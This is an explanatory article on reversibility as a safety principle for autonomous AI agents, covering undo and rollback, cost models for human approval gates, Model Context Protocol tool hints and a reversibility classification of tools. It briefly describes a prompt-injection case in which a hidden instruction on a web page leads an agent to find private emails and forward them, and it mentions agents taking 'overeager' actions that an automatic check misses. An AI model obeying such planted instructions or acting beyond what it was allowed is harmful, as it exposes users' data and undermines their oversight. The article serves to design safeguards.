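# Reversibility as a safety principle for autonomous software agents: undo, drafts and irreversible actions

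## What it means to undo an agent's action

Reversibility, as a safety principle, means building a system so that whoever runs it can undo its mistakes, and keeping the strictest checks for mistakes that nobody can undo. Databases and text editors have relied on undo for decades. The principle now matters for a newer kind of software, the *agent*, in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person choosing each step. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines AI agents in much the same way, as systems that perceive their surroundings, act on them partly by themselves, and use tools when a goal requires it.

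A language model on its own only produces text. To change anything else, an agent makes *tool calls*, each a single request for other software to do something, such as run a command, edit a record or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The programmer lists the available tools and how to format a request. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary code then carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. A *side effect* is any change a tool call makes outside the agent's own working text, whether intended or not.

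Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up its customer records and notify the customers affected. The run might go as follows.

1. The agent searches the database for customers who appear twice. The search returns forty pairs of records and changes nothing.
2. It merges each pair, keeping the email address from the older record and the street address from the newer one, and deletes the newer record.
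3. It emails all forty customers, quoting the street address now on file.
4. One of them replies that she has never lived there. She shares her name with another customer, and the agent has merged two different women.

The agent has now damaged the company's records and sent a woman's home address to a stranger. How much of this the company can undo depends first on what it is trying to restore.

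### The agent's context and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the state of a running agent into two layers. The "epistemic state" is the agent's context, which consists of the conversation so far and the information gathered in it. The "world state" is everything the agent's actions have changed outside that context. Because the context is data, an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. An operator can restore the world state only in part, depending on which actions produced it.

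In the example, an operator could delete everything in the conversation after the first search. The forty records would stay merged and the forty emails would stay in the recipients' inboxes, but the agent would have no record of sending the emails and might well send them again. A description of a *rollback*, which means undoing one or more past actions, therefore needs to specify what is rolled back, because rolling back the context alone can make matters worse.

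Even cutting back the context takes more than deleting lines from a chat. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it also requires removing abandoned turns in the saved session history, unfinished writes to the agent's long-term memory, and data cached on the server that runs the model. "Always" in Zhai and colleagues' account is best read as a claim about what is possible if someone finds every copy.

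Some coding agents let the user undo changes to the layers separately. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a feature that restores project files while leaving the conversation intact, and the rewind menu in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore the code alone or the code and the conversation together. Keeping the conversation lets the agent take account of what went wrong, but the context then describes files that no longer exist in that form. *Planarian* (2026), which proposes a system for managing agents' state, therefore requires that recovery cover both the local machine and remote services and keep the two consistent with the agent's context. Few designs do this much. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time and found only 27 that offer any rollback mechanism.

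### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

*Restoration* returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. If the company saved its customer table before the merge, it can load the saved copy to recover both women's records. Zhai and colleagues express this as an action *a* having an inverse *a*⁻¹, such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing.

*Compensation* is a further action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight may be able to cancel it for a fee. The traveller no longer has the unwanted ticket but has lost the fee, and the airline's records show both the booking and the cancellation.

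An action is *irreversible* when there is no available way to restore the previous state or acceptably compensate for the action's effects. The standard example is deleting the only copy of a dataset.

Both boundaries are less sharp than the definitions suggest. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created a table with automatic row numbering in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted the table. An empty internal bookkeeping table remained. The leftover table would matter to almost no one, but the database had not returned to its earlier state, so they count the deletion as compensation.

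The boundary between compensation and irreversibility matters more, and the literature disagrees about where it lies. Zhai and colleagues give a mistaken email followed by a correction as an example of compensation. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, likewise hold that a cancellation message can counterbalance a wrong notification. Waghmare and Sufi, who sort actions on a graded scale, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which view is right seems to depend on what the email contained. A correction can repair nearly all the harm of a wrong meeting time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a woman's home address to a stranger.

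These definitions depend heavily on the word "acceptable", and so on who decides what is acceptable. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, it is the "principal", the actor whose ability to recover is being assessed. That works for a cancellation fee, which the principal pays, but badly for the leaked address, because the person who bears the loss has no say in whether an apology makes up for it.

### Where the distinctions come from

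The idea that some actions need different treatment because nobody can take them back is much older than language models. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, set it out for databases. A transaction is a group of actions that must take effect together or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. If the transaction fails halfway, the system has to deal with the actions already taken, and Gray sorted these into three kinds:

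- *Unprotected* actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is one.
- *Protected* actions are those the system can and must undo, such as ordinary changes to database records.
- *Real* actions allow no undo once done. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

For every protected action, the system writes a log entry from which it can recover the old value. Gray compared the log to the string Theseus followed back out of the Labyrinth. Following it reversed his entry but not the killing of the Minotaur, which was not a protected object. The system holds real actions until the *commit*, the moment at which the transaction becomes final. After the commit, it can no longer undo even protected changes this way. If a firm has underpaid someone, it runs a new, compensating transaction that pays the difference.

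This kind of undo depends on hiding a transaction's changes from everyone else until the commit, as Gray's database does, so that nobody builds on a change that may disappear. Agents often lack this protection because a tool call often commits by itself. When Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that writes to SQLite, each update was already final by the time the tool returned its result, and a later rollback command found no open transaction. Gray saw the same difficulty in the work of a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel with three different companies. The customer thinks of the bookings as one trip, but each is already a finished deal, so if the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot abort anything and has to arrange a separate cancellation with each company. A software agent that works across several services is in much the same position.

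*The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016), a list that goes back to 1985, gives "Permit easy reversal of actions" as its sixth rule. It explains that people who know they can undo an error are less anxious and more willing to try unfamiliar options. It adds that the unit of reversal may be a single action, a data-entry task or a whole group of actions. For an agent, the group is often the sensible unit, since a company that discovers a faulty clean-up will want to reverse all forty merges together. The rule assumes that the user sees the result of each action almost immediately, whereas an agent's operator may not look until hours later.

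### The planning definition

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, supplies an exact definition. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, gave it a general form, and a later paper by the same group, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues' *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, restates it. A state *s* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and it deletes some facts and adds others:

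*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The action is reversible in *s* if there is some sequence π of available actions that leads back to *s*:

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

Under this definition, whether an action is reversible depends on the state in which it is taken and on which other actions are available. If the agent loses the tool that creates records, for example, deleting a record becomes irreversible, even though the deletion itself has not changed.

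The definition requires only that an undo exist, not that anyone can find it. Suppose an agent clears the "do not call" mark from every customer record, whether or not the record had one. Each record has a correct undo (set the mark again, or do nothing), so the action is reversible in every state. But no single undo is correct for all the records, and the agent can no longer tell from the records which one to apply. Morak and colleagues call an action uniformly reversible when one fixed sequence undoes it from every starting state under consideration. They prove that this can hold for all possible states only if the action's precondition already fixes every fact that the action and its undo touch. A tool that clears the mark only from records that have it is uniformly reversible, because setting the mark is always the correct undo. If an action isn't uniformly reversible, the operator needs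 some other source of information about the past, usually a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the earlier state.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi turn these considerations into a practical test with three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the prior state, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. Planning models can easily omit this last condition because they seldom represent what outside parties have read.

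| Action | Is the prior state on record? | Can the actor write it back? | Is the change still unknown to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file after saving a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing a post, then deleting it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making a bank transfer that has settled | Yes | No | No |

The private file passes, and copying the old version over the new one restores it. But if a colleague with access has added a paragraph in the meantime, copying the old version back also destroys that paragraph, even though the file then matches its starting state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat protecting *later work*, meaning legitimate changes that others make after the agent's action, as a separate condition.

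Deleting the public post restores the website but doesn't erase what people learned, copied or passed on while the post was up.

The bank transfer shows why a good record is not enough to undo an action. The bank's ledger lists both balances exactly, but the sender has no authority to take money out of the payee's account, and the payee may have spent it. Zhai et al. and Yang et al. both use settled payments as examples of irreversible actions. A payee who agrees to send the money back provides compensation, but the sender cannot count on this.

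### Why the name of an action is not enough

The same tool can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another, and the steps needed to undo an action can also vary. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shops online. Every step costs one unit except returning a delivered item, which costs ten. Undoing an order means getting back to the point where the item was in the cart. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches again and adds the item to the cart, at a total cost of three. If it has shipped, the agent must return it before searching and adding it again, and the total is twelve. The product may also sell out while the agent is trying to put it back in the cart, which forces another search. This can happen repeatedly, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

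Closing a browser tab can only sometimes be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. Knowing only that an agent closed a tab is therefore not enough to tell whether unsaved writing was lost.

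Permission is also separate from reversibility. The company in the example allowed its agent to send email, but that did not make the email retrievable. An agent may also be allowed to delete records but not create them, in which case it can do damage that only someone else can repair.

Whether an action can be reversed also does not determine how much harm it does. Deleting the only copy of an old shopping list is irreversible but harmless. An agent tidying up notifications might switch off the temperature alarm on a vaccine store, and one click would restore the setting exactly. But if the cooling fails overnight and nobody switches the alarm back on until morning, the vaccines will be ruined, even though the action could have been reversed in time.

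## Why the ability to undo allows faster and broader automation

An operator who can undo an agent's mistakes does not have to prevent every one of them. The case for wider automation starts from this point and runs as follows:

1. Checking each action before the agent takes it is slow, and often harder than judging the result.
2. If someone can reverse a bad result cheaply, letting it happen costs little.
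3. For actions of this kind, people can therefore review results afterwards instead of approving requests beforehand.
4. Later review takes less time and does not keep the agent waiting, so the same people can delegate more work, and more kinds of work.

The ability to undo can broaden automation as well as speed it up. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen observes that many people give an agent read-only access to their email, or no access at all, because one bad message could do too much harm. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) If every outgoing email waited as a draft, they would have less reason to restrict the agent's access.

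*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this view, someone who can reverse an agent's work has a reason to move from approver to observer even if the agent has not improved.

### GoEx and review after the fact

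Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that, for language-model agents, judging an action's result ("post-facto validation") is often much easier than checking the action in advance ("pre-facto validation"), because people find code hard to understand. Suppose an agent writes a script to rename several hundred photographs by date. The user can judge the result by opening the folder and looking, but to approve the script in advance they would have to work out what it will do with a photograph that has no date.

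The authors accept that this does not hold for everything. They write that tasting a cake is a better test than reading the recipe, but that checking the process may be better for an audit report. A report can look sound even if nobody examined the accounts.

GoEx, the system they built, sits between the language model and the services it uses. It relies on undo where it can and on "damage confinement" where it cannot. The undo works differently for different targets:

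- For online services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. When the table has no entry, a language model proposes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. The authors accept that the model may get each new reversal wrong once. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions on it.
- For databases, the user can have the model write a reverse operation or can keep the transaction open until a person commits it. An open transaction gives a reliable undo but slows the system down, and other users may have to wait.
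- For files, GoEx uses Git, a program that records successive versions of a folder.

GoEx can also test a reversal written by the model. It runs the action and then the reversal on a copy of the files, or on a small mock database, and checks whether this restores the original contents.

Damage confinement limits the harm from actions that can't be undone. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. GoEx handles this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's login details. A request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, gives the agent access to Slack but not to the bank account, though the agent could still send the wrong message on Slack.

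Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi would call that message irreversible, since colleagues may already have read it. Patil and colleagues also describe a design rather than a trial, and do not measure whether people catch more errors by looking at results than by looking at requests. The first step of the argument is therefore plausible but untested in their paper, and it seems strong for photographs but weak for audits.

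### When a check beforehand is worth its cost

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the chance that an action is an error, and *X* the expected loss from each error that gets through. Prior review costs *r* per action and misses a share *m* of the errors. Later review costs *v* per action. The operator can let the agent act first and review afterwards, or can add a confirmation gate, a point at which each action waits for approval, and then carry out the same later review. The expected costs per action are:

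Acting first: *v* + *pX*

Gate, then later review: *r* + *v* + *pmX*

The gate costs the operator less when *p*(1 − *m*)*X*, the loss it prevents, is greater than *r*, the cost of preventing that loss. The cost of later review doesn't affect the comparison because both policies include it.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable values, that 2% of an agent's actions are errors. Reviewing an action before the agent takes it costs $0.50, about half a minute for someone paid $60 an hour, and misses 20% of errors. Reviewing it afterward costs $0.05. An error costs $5 if someone undoes it in time and $200 if nobody does.

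| Share of errors undone in time | Expected loss per error (*X*) | Cost of acting first | Cost with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $14.75 | $0.35 | $0.61 |
| About 87% | $31.25 | $0.68 | $0.68 |
| None | $200 | $4.05 | $1.35 |

The gate cuts the total cost by two thirds when no errors are undone in time, but raises it when 95% are. The two policies break even at about 87%, so on these numbers an operator who can undo four errors out of five should still check everything first.

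The result also depends on how reliable the agent is. If people undo 95% of errors in time, the gate is worthwhile only when the agent errs on more than about 4% of its actions. If they can undo none, that threshold falls to about 0.3%, or one action in 320. Gates are therefore less useful for more reliable agents, but an agent has to be very reliable before the gate on irreversible actions stops being worthwhile.

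Now suppose that 95% of actions are of a kind that someone can always undo in time, that the other 5% are irreversible, and that the operator knows which are which. The operator then no longer has to treat every action alike, and putting a gate only on the irreversible ones lowers the average cost to $0.21, less than under either uniform policy. This is the practical argument for reversibility as a safety principle, and it depends on being able to sort actions in advance.

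In the model, the gate is a person who takes half a minute per action and may miss more errors as approvals pile up. Software can check actions far more cheaply. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's figures for an automatic check on its coding agent. The check missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, close to the 20% assumed above, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic. If such a check cost two cents an action, it would be worth running even when people could undo every error, since it would prevent about eight cents of expected loss, though false alarms would offset some of the gain. The ability to undo is therefore a reason to avoid slow human approval of reversible actions, but not to drop cheap checks.

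### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed a related idea in economics by analysing decisions that permanently destroy a natural environment. Their example, as Sunstein (2008) retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to logging. They can still log the forest later if they preserve it now, but logging is effectively irreversible. When they do not yet know what the forest is worth, it makes sense to pay something to keep the choice open.

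Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the two papers established that someone facing an irreversible, all-or-nothing investment with uncertain future benefits should put it off if more information may arrive, even if waiting has a cost.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to permanently delete an old archive. Keeping it for a year costs $10 a month, or $120. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for it, in which case its loss would cost the company $1,000. The company will know within a month whether the auditor wants it. If the only choices are to delete the archive now or keep it all year, deleting is cheaper, with an expected cost of $100. But if the company can wait a month before deciding, the expected cost falls to $21: $10 for the first month, plus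 a 10% chance of paying another $110 to keep the archive for the rest of the year.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains that the simpler comparison leaves out the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if possible. Here the company would regret the deletion one time in ten, and would then be $890 worse off than if it had kept the archive (the $1,000 loss minus $110 in storage), so the omitted expected loss is $89. Deleting at once would make sense only if it saved more than $89 in the first month, but it saves only $10.

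This advice to wait is compatible with faster automation because an undo lets the agent act now and the company commit later. If the agent moves the archive to a trash folder that empties after a month, the clean-up happens today, and the company makes the final decision once it knows about the auditor. The company pays for storage in the meantime to keep that option.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delaying a decision gains nothing if the delay cannot reduce uncertainty. An undo window is likewise worthless if nobody checks what the agent did before the window closes.

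Economists have disagreed about how far the result holds when the decision is how much to invest and benefits do not rise in proportion to the investment. Some found that it often fails under those conditions, while Narain and colleagues argue that the exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. Some evidence also suggests that people behave as the theory recommends. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction that someone who expects better information later will take a less irreversible position now, and found strong support for it.

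Sunstein points out that there may be irreversible losses whichever option is chosen, and the same difficulty applies directly to agents. Cutting emissions uses money that nobody can recover, but failing to cut them warms the planet. Similarly, if an agent waits for permission to disconnect a server while an intruder is copying its files, the theft can't be undone. An operator therefore can't assume that making the agent wait for approval is always the cautious choice.

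### One-way and two-way doors

A popular business version of this idea comes from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's 2015 letter to shareholders, quoted in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (McGregor, 2016). Bezos used "one-way doors" for consequential decisions that are nearly or completely irreversible, and wanted people to make them slowly, after wide consultation. He considered most decisions to be reversible "two-way doors", which people should make quickly. He thought large companies tend to use the slow process for both, and that this makes them sluggish, timid and less inventive.

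According to the longer extract in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?*, Bezos wanted individuals or small groups with good judgment to make reversible decisions. According to a footnote, companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions do not survive. The following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, adds that most decisions need only about 70% of the information one would like to have. It also says that for people who are good at correcting course, being wrong may cost less than they expect, while being slow is sure to be expensive.

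Bezos's argument is the cost model in words, with slowness as *r*. It applies to agents with two qualifications. First, his one-way doors are consequential as well as irreversible, so deleting an old shopping list would not require slow deliberation even if it couldn't be undone. Second, he assumes that whoever made the decision will notice if it goes badly. A manager who reorganises a department has to work in it afterwards, but an agent may have finished its run and lost its context long before the trouble appears.

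### How much of what agents do is irreversible

If most of an agent's actions were irreversible, the ability to undo would not save much checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) estimates how common such actions are. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms' software uses to access its models. Claude then judged each call in context, including the agent's instructions and the preceding conversation.

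Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand. Those that reported no human involvement were nearly always right, but those that reported human involvement were sometimes wrong. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds.

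The 0.8% is also an uncertain estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that edit files repeatedly. An agent that answers customers probably has a much higher share of irreversible actions. Claude judged the calls one at a time, and Anthropic could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. For example, changing an address in a database looks reversible on its own, even if the next call prints that address on a letter. Anthropic also could not tell live use from tests, so some of the actions may not have been real.

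Even if the figure is right, such a small share of calls can carry most of the risk. If reversible and irreversible calls go wrong equally often, and a reversible error costs $5, the irreversible 0.8% accounts for half of all expected losses when an irreversible error costs $620, or 124 times as much. At the $200 used earlier, the share would be about a quarter, and at $5,000 it would be almost nine tenths. Losing a customer database could easily cost more than that.

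Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the risk adds up over a long run. If those calls were scattered at random, an agent making a hundred calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. A gate on those calls alone would interrupt such a run less than once on average, which is a light burden if the gate can recognise them.

### Errors that people notice too late

An error counts toward the 95% in the worked example only if an undo exists and someone notices the error while the undo still works. When an undo exists for 95% of errors, acting first remains the better policy only if people notice at least about 91% of those errors in time.

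That requirement is hard to meet. In the customer-records example, the company learned about its false merge only because one of the women wrote back. Patil and colleagues list delayed feedback among the main problems for agents, partly because other work may build on a mistake before anyone finds it.

An operator can respond by making the undo window longer, scheduling the review to fall within it, or running automatic tests as soon as the agent has acted. Tests suit software particularly well. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A gate may not do much better in those fields, because a reviewer who cannot recognise a bad contract after the agent has filed it will probably not recognise it beforehand either. Reviewing the process helps there, as with the audit report,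 but it takes time whether it happens before or after the agent acts.

### Errors that pile up faster than review

People make mistakes one at a time, but miclchen remarks that an agent can make a hundred in a minute. miclchen also estimates that a person can skim twenty routine actions in two to five minutes if the software presents them well, which is 240 to 600 actions an hour. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, one reviewer would leave at least 3,200 unreviewed at the end of an eight-hour day. At a 2% error rate, about 64 of those would be mistakes.

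The cost model treats each error separately, so it does not capture how an error becomes harder to undo the longer it goes uncorrected. For example, a wrong address that sits in the database all day may end up on invoices, delivery labels and a tax form, and reversing the original edit will not correct any of them.

An approval gate prevents a backlog of unreviewed actions because the agent cannot go faster than the person approving them. With later review, the agent can get ahead of the reviewer unless the operator restricts it, for instance by pausing it whenever the number of unreviewed actions reaches a limit. Patil and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that a user can commit or roll back the whole group, which at least makes the cleanup quicker. Slower work may never produce a backlog. In miclchen's example of a recruiting agent, an hour's work produces 17 actions, which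 take perhaps three to five minutes to review.

### Whether undo encourages carelessness

People and agents may both pay less attention if they believe they can undo everything. In one experiment, agents given an undo tool acted more. This is not necessarily bad, since an agent that hesitates over every harmless edit is not very useful.

In the worked example with 95% of errors undone in time, removing the gate saves money until the error rate rises from 2% to about 3.8%, so carelessness would have to nearly double the number of mistakes to cancel the gain. Each extra percentage point of errors adds five cents to the average cost of an action that someone can always undo, and two dollars to the cost of one that nobody can. The greater danger is probably that careless habits formed on reversible actions spread to irreversible ones. An operator can guard against this by keeping the gate on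 irreversible actions, and perhaps also by keeping snapshots that the agent does not know about.

Usage data gives some reassurance that people keep supervising agents after they stop approving each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and it advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The data fits that conclusion but does not show whether the interruptions caught the errors that mattered. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent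 harder tasks, which need more human input.

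## Judging in advance whether an action can be undone

Gating only irreversible actions works if the system can recognise them before the agent takes them. The system can look up a label written for the tool, search for actions that would reverse the call, or use an estimate learned from experience. Labels are the simplest option, and one standard for connecting agents to tools already supports them.

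### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

That standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a *server* offers tools and a *client*, the program that runs the agent, calls them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the hints and the answer a client should assume when one is missing.

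| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can it delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

None of these questions is about whether an action can be undone, and a truthful answer can mislead. Overwriting a file is destructive, but anyone with a saved copy can reverse it. Sending an email only adds something, so a server can truthfully mark it as non-destructive even though nobody can take the message back. Deleting a file is idempotent because deleting it again changes nothing more, but that doesn't make the file recoverable.

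The protocol also doesn't stop a server from deliberately marking a tool as read-only and then using it to delete the user's files. When the project was considering the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project decided to call all the flags hints and let each client choose how much to rely on them, based on the information it has about the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, takes the stricter position that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. In practice, according to the blog post, most clients trust a server simply because someone installed it.

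A false hint does more damage when it makes the client skip a necessary confirmation, because the user may lose the files, than when it makes the client ask for an unnecessary one, which takes the user a few seconds. A client can therefore act on a warning from an untrusted source, but it should not skip a confirmation because that source says an action is safe.

Even a truthful hint about one tool can't reveal a risk that depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. For example, a tool that searches a mailbox changes nothing, but if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can hide an instruction in a page that makes the agent look up private emails and forward them. The Model Context Protocol post therefore recommends using hints to decide when to show a warning, and network controls or an isolated environment for anything that needs a guarantee.

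### Five classes of reversibility

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi, whose conditions for exact restoration appeared earlier, published a scale specifically about undo. It has five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples come from their labels for tools that work with Git and SQLite.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act freely | Viewing changes that are ready to save in Git |
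| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Saving a version in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Resetting the set of changes ready to save in Git |
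| R4, irreversible | Nothing available would be enough | Never act without authorisation | Running a query that writes to a database |

A class describes a call that works as intended, so the scheme does not cover tool malfunctions. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one. Changing access rights or credentials counts as R3 even when one command would change them back, so R3 reflects an action's sensitivity as well as its recoverability.

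The label starts from the broadest action a tool can take, and rules can then lower it for particular arguments (the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool). For example, if a file-editing tool has a preview mode that shows a proposed change without making it, a rule can put preview calls in R0 while real edits keep their higher class. A call with a missing or malformed argument keeps the higher class unless a rule explicitly covers that case.

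A rule that checks only the first word of a database command can let some changes through. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a command beginning with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend rules that recognise a narrow form of command known to be safe, instead of rules that look for dangerous words.

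An operator can also lower an action's class by changing the circumstances. If the operator's system backs up a private file before each edit and confirms that the copy exists, an edit can move down to R1. If the backup fails, the original class applies again. Backups cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

A tool with no label and no trusted hints counts as R4 because wrongly assuming that an action is reversible costs more than wrongly assuming that it is irreversible. With the invented numbers in the earlier cost model, treating an irreversible action as reversible raises the expected cost by $2.70, since the action goes ahead without a gate, while treating an always-reversible action as irreversible wastes $0.42 on an unnecessary check. On those numbers, an unfamiliar action is worth gating whenever the chance that it is irreversible exceeds about 13%.

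### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used their scale to label 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They drafted the labels with AI assistance and still describe the labels as drafts. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included every tool in R1 and R2 and about 34 from each of the other classes.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Share of all tools | Rated in the review | Same class in the review |
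|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 148 | 75 |

Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched, about half. The sample overrepresents the small middle classes, and reweighting the results by class size raises the match rate to about 74%. But the labels matched well only at the ends of the scale, for 58 of 68 tools in R0 and R4, compared with 17 of 80 in the three classes between them.

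R1 labels matched the review least often, for only one tool out of 31. The review moved 15 of the other tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. This is a serious problem for the case for faster automation, because R1 lets an agent make a change first and report it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi attribute differences in the review partly to different assumptions about who might see a change and who has the authority to reverse it. A tool's description can't settle either point. An edit to a record may be restorable in a private test database but not in one that customers can see.

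The review can't show which label was right in each case. Sufi is a coauthor of the scheme, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved AI suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong, because it put a browser search tool in R0 although the tool can write its results to a file. AI also contributed to both the registry and the review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working separately.

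Waghmare and Sufi also checked whether MCP's own hints would have produced the same classes. They assigned tools marked read-only to R0, all other open-world tools to R4, and the remaining closed-world tools to R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with hints they could compare, 118 landed in a different class than in the registry, 85 higher and 33 lower. This conversion cannot produce R2, because no combination of hints can indicate a refund or a cancellation fee.

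A client that asked for approval for tools rated R2 or higher would have made a different decision on 61 tools if it had used the hints instead of the registry. If the registry is correct, the client would have asked unnecessarily about 41 of them and failed to ask about 20. Ten tools that the registry rates R4 had hints marking them as read-only.

Software can apply such labels consistently even when the labels are wrong. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its argument rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules. A better test is to carry out the documented undo and compare the results. When Waghmare and Sufi did this for saving a version in Git, the undo failed to restore everything if a merge was in progress.

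### The reversibility ratio of a task

Once every tool has a label, an operator can estimate before a run how much of the agent's work might be hard to undo. Zhai and colleagues define the *reversibility ratio* of a task *T* as

ρ(*T*) = (number of tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (number of tools available for *T*)

If an agent has ten tools, of which one books tickets, one sends email, and the other eight only read data or make exactly reversible changes, its ratio is 0.8. Waghmare and Sufi's whole registry would have a ratio of 0.68 if R0 and R1 are counted as the equivalent classes.

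The ratio is based on the tools available to an agent, not the calls it makes. But Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* whose effects cannot be freely undone. For the agent above, that would be 20 out of 100. The conclusion holds only if the agent uses the ticket and email tools at least in proportion to their number, and it might use them once or sixty times. More than a fifth of the tools in the registry are irreversible, whereas Anthropic judged only 0.8% of calls to be irreversible. The two samples cover different tools, but such a gap would be expected if agents read and edit far more often than they send.

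The ratio is more useful for comparing designs. It rises when a designer removes an email tool the agent doesn't need or replaces permanent deletion with a move to the trash.

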